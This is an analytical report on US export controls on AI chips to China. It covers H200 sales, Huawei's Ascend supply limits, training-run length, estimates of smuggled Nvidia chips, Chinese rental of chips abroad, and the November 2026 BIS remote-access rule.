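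IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the list of restricted properties. This would have closed the gap, but chips have many properties, and a designer can look for one that the next rule leaves out. Australian prawn fishers did much the same when they lengthened their headropes. Restricting every property that matters would come close to banning the chip.

### The H200 and Beijing's resistance

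In December 2025 President Trump instead allowed sales of the H200, a chip that was not deliberately weakened. It matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory bandwidth. BIS reviews sales case by case, with security conditions, and the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where they incur the 25% tariff. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, buyers would pay 25% more, far less than the 80% premium in the A100 example.

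McGuire warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports on that scale didn't happen, mostly because Beijing didn't want the chips. The US Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese buyers, but in July its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

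According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials were reluctant to allow H200 purchases because they feared that large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry, and because they saw a cybersecurity risk. They agreed to let companies buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in total, if each company explained how many it needed and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity and thought self-sufficiency was still China's goal.

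ByteDance and Tencent received Nvidia H200 chips in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

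Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong warehouses by November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Those chips could handle twenty of the example runs at once and would need around 1.2 gigawatts. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, enough to complete the example run in 293 days.

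Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to send more. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why. Those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. If they included all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have sold for only $4,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales, or the stockpile is smaller than the two sources believed.

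When China refused the weaker H20, McGuire judged the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But Beijing was still restricting the better chip in November 2026, so it now seems more likely that China wanted to protect Huawei and Huawei's Chinese competitors. For most of 2026, China itself limited how far this approach could go.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Beijing's policy depends on having enough domestic chips, and estimates of the supply vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000. The highest figure includes chips built from silicon that Huawei had obtained abroad through front companies.

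High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tightest limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and would run short around the end of 2025. Samsung supplied seven million of them in December 2024, in the month between the announcement of the US restrictions and when they took full effect. Those seven million stacks are enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's output for 2025.

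After that, Huawei depends on CXMT, China's main memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million without the memory shortage.

Chip manufacturing is the other possible limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced equipment and is limited to a process that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, used for the A100 in 2020. Reportedly, fewer than half of SMIC's chips are usable, against 90% at TSMC for the same generation. Patel and colleagues still expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thought a modest part of it would be enough for millions of Ascends. McGuire is more sceptical and suspects that Huawei weakened the Ascend 950 because SMIC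 was struggling to make enough good chips.

China's requests in trade talks support the memory explanation. Its negotiators asked Washington to relax the limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the tools for making it, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, but Nvidia was mostly absent, so they could have a large market share even if there were few of them.

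### When waiting beats running longer

Running time looks like the one input without a ceiling, because nobody can restrict the calendar. Sevilla and colleagues showed why it has one anyway. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline *T* has to choose a date *S* to buy chips and start. Chips improve at a rate *g* each year, so the computation it gets for each dollar is proportional to:

*e^(gS) × (T − S)*

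A developer who starts training a month later gets better chips but has a month less to use them. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/*g* years, where *g* is the yearly rate at which chips improve. At 28% a year, that is about three and a half years.

Training methods also improve, and a developer usually has to choose one at the start of a run. In the original estimate, adding the rate of that improvement to *g* cut the limit on run length to 1.2 years. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, and including them cut the limit to 6.5 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which developers can install new chips during a run. Developers then have less reason to wait for a larger budget, and the limit rises to 10.2 months.

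A separate update by Epoch AI uses newer estimates, with methods improving threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35:

*1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months*

The limit on run length is estimated at 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. An 8.6-month run gets 2.6 times as much computation from the same chips as a 100-day run. The 317-day run on 29,000 A100s exceeds the limit by almost two months, so a developer would do better to find about 36,000 A100s and finish in time.

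Export controls favour longer runs, because a developer who can't buy next year's chips gains nothing by waiting for them. If only training methods improve, at threefold a year, the formula gives a limit of 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months, which is slightly longer than the 317-day run. Faster progress in methods lowers the limit. At sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, even a developer with no access to better chips should stop in under seven months.

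Developers don't seem to plan like this. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from an Epoch AI mentoring programme for Harvard students, compares the theory with 95 past runs. On average, those runs used chips that were already two and a half years old. New chips also come out only every year or two, so a short delay often brings no improvement, and a company can use its chips for other work once a run ends. The theory therefore explains developers' choices badly. Its upper limits held up better, since the longest run in the data lasted six months.

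Longer runs are also becoming less useful as a substitute for better chips. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and would reach the limit of eight or nine months around May 2027. Once unrestricted developers also train for that long, a restricted one can't catch up by running longer.

### Can quantity make up for quality?

Patel and colleagues compare whole systems to argue that more chips can make up for weaker ones. CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's rack on total speed and memory, and China has the electricity to run it. McGuire compares total production instead. He calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produced would fall as a share of Nvidia's, from about 5% to 2%. A hundredfold increase in the number of chips by 2027 would still leave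 Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

These claims are compatible because a developer doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to train one model. On his most generous assumptions, McGuire expects Huawei to build just under 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, and the example run needs 96. Huawei could supply that many even if memory supply limited production to 300,000 chips a year, as long as one developer got about an eighth of them. Blablová and Rahman note that in practice dozens of Chinese developers share the supply and use much of it for inference.

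Using more chips to make up for worse ones works much less well when the largest training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 480 CloudMatrix systems for 100 days, and one five times larger would need 2,400, or more than 900,000 chips. Even in McGuire's generous forecast, the number of Huawei chips grows only two to two and a half times a year, and each chip improves little. Blablová and Rahman similarly conclude that Chinese developers can still train frontier models, but at a cost that puts them at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

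If the largest training runs level off, Huawei can produce enough chips for them in a few years. If they keep growing fivefold a year, a Chinese developer relying on domestic chips will need a larger share of the country's supply for each new model, until there aren't enough chips for even one.

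## Smuggled chips: quantity, price and delay

A Chinese developer that can't get enough Ascends can also buy banned Nvidia chips from smugglers. Selling them isn't a crime inside China, so dealers advertise openly. Nobody keeps an official count, but the most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

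Smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e, which is about 3% of the world's AI chips but about a third of China's computing power. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of the worldwide share, but the controls were meant to keep these chips from China.

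### Two ways to count

Epoch AI's first method counts chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China. Its researchers used indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 to add up the chips that had allegedly gone to China or disappeared. The total is about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it, one involving servers from the US company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider (111,000 H100e).

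Some of those chips may never have reached China, and many smugglers never get caught. The estimate therefore needs two corrections:

*Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e. The total then depends on the detection rate:

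| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That is almost the same spread as the table, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI bases its middle value of 25% on analogies with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a chip smuggler once can expose years of earlier deals. That seems reasonable, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 50%. Epoch AI's report also gives the top of the range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

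At a detection rate of 25%, each chip alleged to have been smuggled adds four to the estimated total, so a mistake about one big case changes the total a lot. If no Megaspeed chips went to China, the 610,000 in the table falls to about 435,000.

The second method estimates sales inside China. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in total. Including buyers who arrange their own imports raises the estimate to around 144,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full version of this method gives 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

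Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two results, giving more weight to the first. Both distributions have a long upper tail, which pulls the blended median up to 660,000, closer to the resale figure. Averaging also narrows the range, but that is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The methods share several cases and rely on much of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

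### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers for the scheme in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, $510 million of servers is roughly 29,000 H100e. If a single developer got them all, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 100 days.

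One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

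Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has established how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. The servers' power needs are a good reason to think a lot of it did. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm and that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity in total.

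The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's total includes the 50,000 that were missing. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice Department is investigating, and Singapore's police told the New York Times in 2025 that they were too (The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*).

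A much larger claim concerns Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive. Two people who know her told The Information, a technology news site, that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of the 466,000 smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025, although the dates may not match and some of the chips may be Megaspeed's. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, that a Chinese data centre linked to her held a rack of GB300s, Blackwell chips that are among Nvidia's most powerful. This is good evidence that Blackwells reached China, but it doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

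Guilty pleas cover far fewer chips than the allegations do. For example, the plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. The head of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company that accounts for about 10,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's list, has pleaded not guilty.

### Other estimates in the same units

Two earlier estimates used similar methods. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, covers 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds 2025. Epoch AI converted both to H100e:

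| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Sum of the medians | 415,000 | 639,000 |

ChinaTalk's own total is 452,000 because it counts all of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as H100s, whereas CNAS assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. The estimates are closer in number of chips (136,000 against 169,000 in 2024). Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumes more H100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025.

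The similar estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to new evidence. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

As a more direct check, CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can claim any stock they like.

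### The 1.5-gigawatt claim

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting those that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The number comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it. The article doesn't give a start date for the total.

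Converting gigawatts to H100e requires assumptions about the chips and what the power figure includes. The earlier whole-site figures were 2.0 kilowatts per H100 and 2.9 kilowatts per Blackwell.

| Assumption | H100e in 1.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| All H100s, power for the whole site | 750,000 |
| Half the power for H100s, half for Blackwells | 1.0 million |
| All Blackwells, power for the whole site | 1.3 million |
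| All Blackwells, power for the chips alone | 3.2 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the server or for cooling. The first three rows are more plausible, because people who describe a data centre in gigawatts usually include more than the chips. If SemiAnalysis included the servers but left out cooling, those three figures would be about 40% higher.

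SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch AI's median would have reached nearly 1.1 million by mid-November 2026, so the two estimates are compatible.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the claim with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could exist without any smuggling, because China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it was first shipped to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

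Prices are better evidence of what the servers contained. In the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, the average server cost $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. An ordinary server costs far less, while one with eight of Nvidia's latest chips costs roughly $400,000 to $550,000 in the United States. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. That would buy 20,000 servers at $550,000 each, the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s.

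Nanos and colleagues call their public sources "infallible", which is too strong. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so some of the $11 billion probably has nothing to do with AI. The average price might be high because importers declared whole racks as single units, or because some servers contained legally licensed chips. But trade data also exclude anything that importers don't declare as a server, and Nanos and colleagues think re-exports from the United States are an even larger source of chips.

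### Huawei's chips from Taiwan

None of these estimates include the Ascend processors that Huawei had made at TSMC in Taiwan through front companies, which may be the largest breach of the chip controls. The controls prohibited TSMC from making these processors for Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies (a die is the piece of silicon that holds a processor).

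An Ascend 910C combines two dies and is equivalent to about 0.77 H100e by ChinaTalk's figures. The TSMC dies were therefore enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or 1.1 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's median for all smuggled Nvidia chips. These totals are upper limits, because some dies are ruined during assembly and Huawei used others in the weaker 910B.

Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, which needed roughly two million dies. SMIC made some of the dies, but Patel and colleagues think Ascend production would have been much lower without the stock from TSMC. Ascends are usually counted as domestic chips, so part of China's apparent self-sufficiency in those years depended on dies made in Taiwan.

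TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Huawei's supply from TSMC also differs from ordinary smuggling because it depended on a single manufacturer. Once TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei could not easily replace the stock it used.

### How quickly smuggled chips arrived

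Smuggling seems to have taken several months to a year to grow after Chinese companies lost legal access to the H800 in October 2023. Until then, they had less need for smugglers. CNAS judged late that year that smugglers were moving relatively few chips. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and in Epoch AI's model, smuggling rises from about 29,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to about 52,000 in the fourth. Those quarterly figures are only a guide, because they follow Nvidia's production schedule rather than observed sales.

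By 2025 the dealers and routes already existed, and smugglers responded to new restrictions much faster. The United States restricted the H20 in April, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips entered China over the next three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that sellers had been promoting Blackwell chips on social media since May, with testing and after-sales support. The $1 billion may include some of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

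The $1 billion doesn't measure leakage from the H20 ban, because smugglers were already operating before April and many of their customers wanted Blackwells whether or not they could buy H20s.

New chips also reached the black market soon after their release. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity around the end of 2024, and smugglers were allegedly diverting them by April 2025. Buyers of smuggled chips were only about four months behind legal buyers, while developers relying on Huawei were years behind.

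### What buyers paid

In 2024 smuggled chips weren't especially expensive. One dealer handled an order of about 2,000 chips for $103 million, roughly twice the normal price, and another sold 4,800 for $230 million, about 1.3 times the normal price. A third order, for 2,400 H100s in servers, cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. That September the Financial Times, cited by CNAS, reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The controls don't seem to have constrained developers tightly at that point.

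The price then rose greatly. The table compares the Chinese price of a server with eight B300s, the later version of Blackwell, to a US factory price of $550,000, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | over 2.2 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | over 4.1 |
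| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | over 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The first and third rows come from traders who spoke to the Financial Times, as retold in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Some reports give a lower US price of $400,000, which would make the early markups larger.

Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the approval of H200 sales in December 2025 didn't stop the price from doubling over the next six months, probably because Beijing let in so few of those chips. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, attributes the rise to US action against indirect shipments. The timing fits, since prosecutors announced the Supermicro case in March and the Commerce Department tightened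 its position on Chinese subsidiaries in May.

The jump between June and September doesn't coincide with any major change in the rules. Speculation may explain part of it. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners rushing into the trade. One middleman flew to Shenzhen in August and joined 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting outside a hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying. After two months he hadn't completed a sale.

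Quoted prices may overstate what most buyers paid. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that B300 servers were on offer in November at five to six times the US price. But *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, quotes a Shenzhen reseller as saying that they had sold out and that buyers were settling for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

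Rental prices are stronger evidence that US restrictions raise costs in China. After the United States restricted remote access in mid-November, the cost of renting a B300 inside China rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks. In the United States, the rental price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, so a worldwide shortage can't explain the Chinese increase.

In the production function used earlier, a chip price 5.5 times the US level corresponds to a 12% cut in the restricted input if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a 29% cut if it is 1, and a 72% cut if it is 2. Chinese buyers in late 2026 therefore either had poor substitutes or were very short of chips. Computing equipment is about three-quarters of a data centre's annual cost, so the 2024 markups raised the cost of a unit of computation by roughly 20% to 75%. Chips at 5.5 times the US price raise it by about 340%, far more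 than the 80% premium for using old A100s at their launch price.

At $3 million a server, each B300 costs $375,000. The same money would rent one in the United States continuously for about six years, so a developer that could still use a foreign data centre would have little reason to buy one at that price.

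## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, because renting a chip doesn't move it or change its owner. For nearly twenty years, US policy had been that providing cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) does not count as an export, as Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* notes.

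The nationality of a chip's owner mattered more than the chip's location. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. ByteDance therefore couldn't freely buy Blackwells for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance. Tang and Tran call this kind of access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

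BIS could have closed the gap earlier by attaching conditions to its export licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, suggests that BIS held back because officials didn't yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, when a US agency began reviewing how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the gap.

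### The main deals

INF Tech's order of 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta, about 5,800 H100e, was small by the standards of China's largest technology companies. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, another version of Blackwell, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100e, enough to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP example run in under three months.

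Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed contracts for five to seven years, so they planned to rely on rented chips for at least the five-year chip life assumed earlier.

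Nobody publishes data on how much of Southeast Asia's capacity serves these customers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The four-country share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. Some of Malaysia's capacity is in Johor, where data centre capacity grew quickly after neighbouring Singapore paused construction.

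These percentages cover data centres of all kinds, so they don't directly measure AI chip capacity, but they do show how much the region's data centre owners depend on a few customers. Bridge and DayOne, which hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators, are linked to China mainly through ByteDance.

### How much computing power China rents

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up what journalists and company statements have revealed about rentals. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025:

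- Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
- Removing the chips that US frontier developers use leaves about 11 million.
- Further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent.

The figure of 9 million H100e makes more sense as a ceiling than as an estimate of what Chinese companies rent, because they could rent that much only if every other cloud customer on that list, including American banks and European universities, rented nothing. King thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000.

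The lower figure could still be too low, because it leaves out unreported deals. It could also be too high for the date it describes, since some announced capacity takes months to install. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but as far as King is aware, they don't share the total with the public or the US government.

Two other estimates are close to the bottom of King's range. A simulation by ChinaTalk gives about 1 million H100e, and IFP reached the same number for 2026. All three estimates probably rely on many of the same news reports, which weakens their agreement as evidence. But even the lowest is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

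IFP also forecast how rented capacity would grow. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which retells a South China Morning Post article, gives these totals in H100e:

| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All computing power available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 23% | 32% |

The shares are IFP's, as reported by Garcia Herrero, and the rounded totals match them closely. In this forecast, renting would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China was going to add, more than Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for any year. About two-thirds of the rental demand was for Southeast Asia. ServerNews reported the forecast in October 2026, three weeks before the United States changed the rule, so it is a useful estimate of what would have happened without the change.

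Estimates of how much renting adds to China's own supply vary more than estimates of the amount rented. According to King, ChinaTalk's 1 million H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%. IFP's figures imply that chips inside China provide 3.6 million H100e, so the same 1 million would be an increase of only 28%. Part of that difference reflects chips that China acquired during 2026, but much of it probably comes from disagreement about how many chips China already had.

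### What renting costs

Tencent's deal works out to $80,000 per chip, or about $3.00 an hour if the contract runs three years and about $1.80 if it runs five.

Epoch AI's cost model, described earlier, provides a benchmark for the cost of owning chips. One gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 480,000 Blackwells and costs $8.5 billion a year, so each chip costs around $17,700 a year, or $2.00 an hour. About $0.50 of the hourly cost covers the building, electricity and everything else except the computing equipment. The rows for smuggled chips below add the same $0.50 to the hourly equivalent of 24% of the server's price per year.

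| How a developer gets a Blackwell | Cost per chip per hour |
|---|---|
| Owning it in a US data centre | $2.00 |
| Tencent's deal, if it lasts five years | $1.80 |
| Tencent's deal, if it lasts three years | $3.00 |
| Renting a B300 in the United States, late 2026 | $7.20 |
| Smuggled B300, at the December 2025 price | $2.60 |
| Smuggled B300, at the early December 2026 price | $10.80 |

These comparisons are rough. The B300 is a better chip than the B200, the ownership figures include no profit, and the smuggled servers would also need networking equipment. The $7.20 is a market price during strong demand, and a customer who signs for several years can probably pay less.

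At the end of 2025, a smuggled chip cost about as much to use as one that Tencent rented, but the largest Chinese companies had reasons besides price to prefer renting. Renting is legal, includes repairs, and can supply the thousands of connected chips in one place that a training run needs. It also spreads the payments over years, while a buyer has to pay a smuggler for the whole server up front. By December 2026, renting was clearly cheaper as well, even at the US market price.

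The rule probably added little to what Chinese customers paid. An American startup without a data centre also has to rent, and nothing in these deals suggests that Chinese customers paid much more than others did. But unlike the American startup, they faced the risk that Washington might cut off their access halfway through a seven-year contract.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new rule is dated 15 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. The text went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

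The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". It applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement now depends on who uses the chip as well as who owns it.

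The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million aggregate TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s*

The new threshold is equivalent to about 300 Blackwells, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta are nearly eight times the threshold, and Tencent's order in Japan is about 45 times. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each country in a large group, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, import chips totaling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The new threshold is 1.5% of that, although it applies to a single site and counts only computing power for the listed customers.

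A developer can still do useful work below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could repeat the training of Ant Group's Ling-Plus in about two months. But the 10²⁶ FLOP example run would take the same chips more than ten years.

Splitting the work among several small sites doesn't avoid the threshold, which also applies to the total across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so any sites that could handle one together would almost certainly count as linked.

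The rule's legal basis is less secure for data centres that already have their chips. If an operator starts to give Chinese customers more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change of use as itself needing a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

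The threat is therefore mostly to an operator's supply of future chips. An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to drop a Chinese tenant, but one with a single finished building and no plans to expand has less to lose and might prefer to keep a tenant that has committed to pay for five more years.

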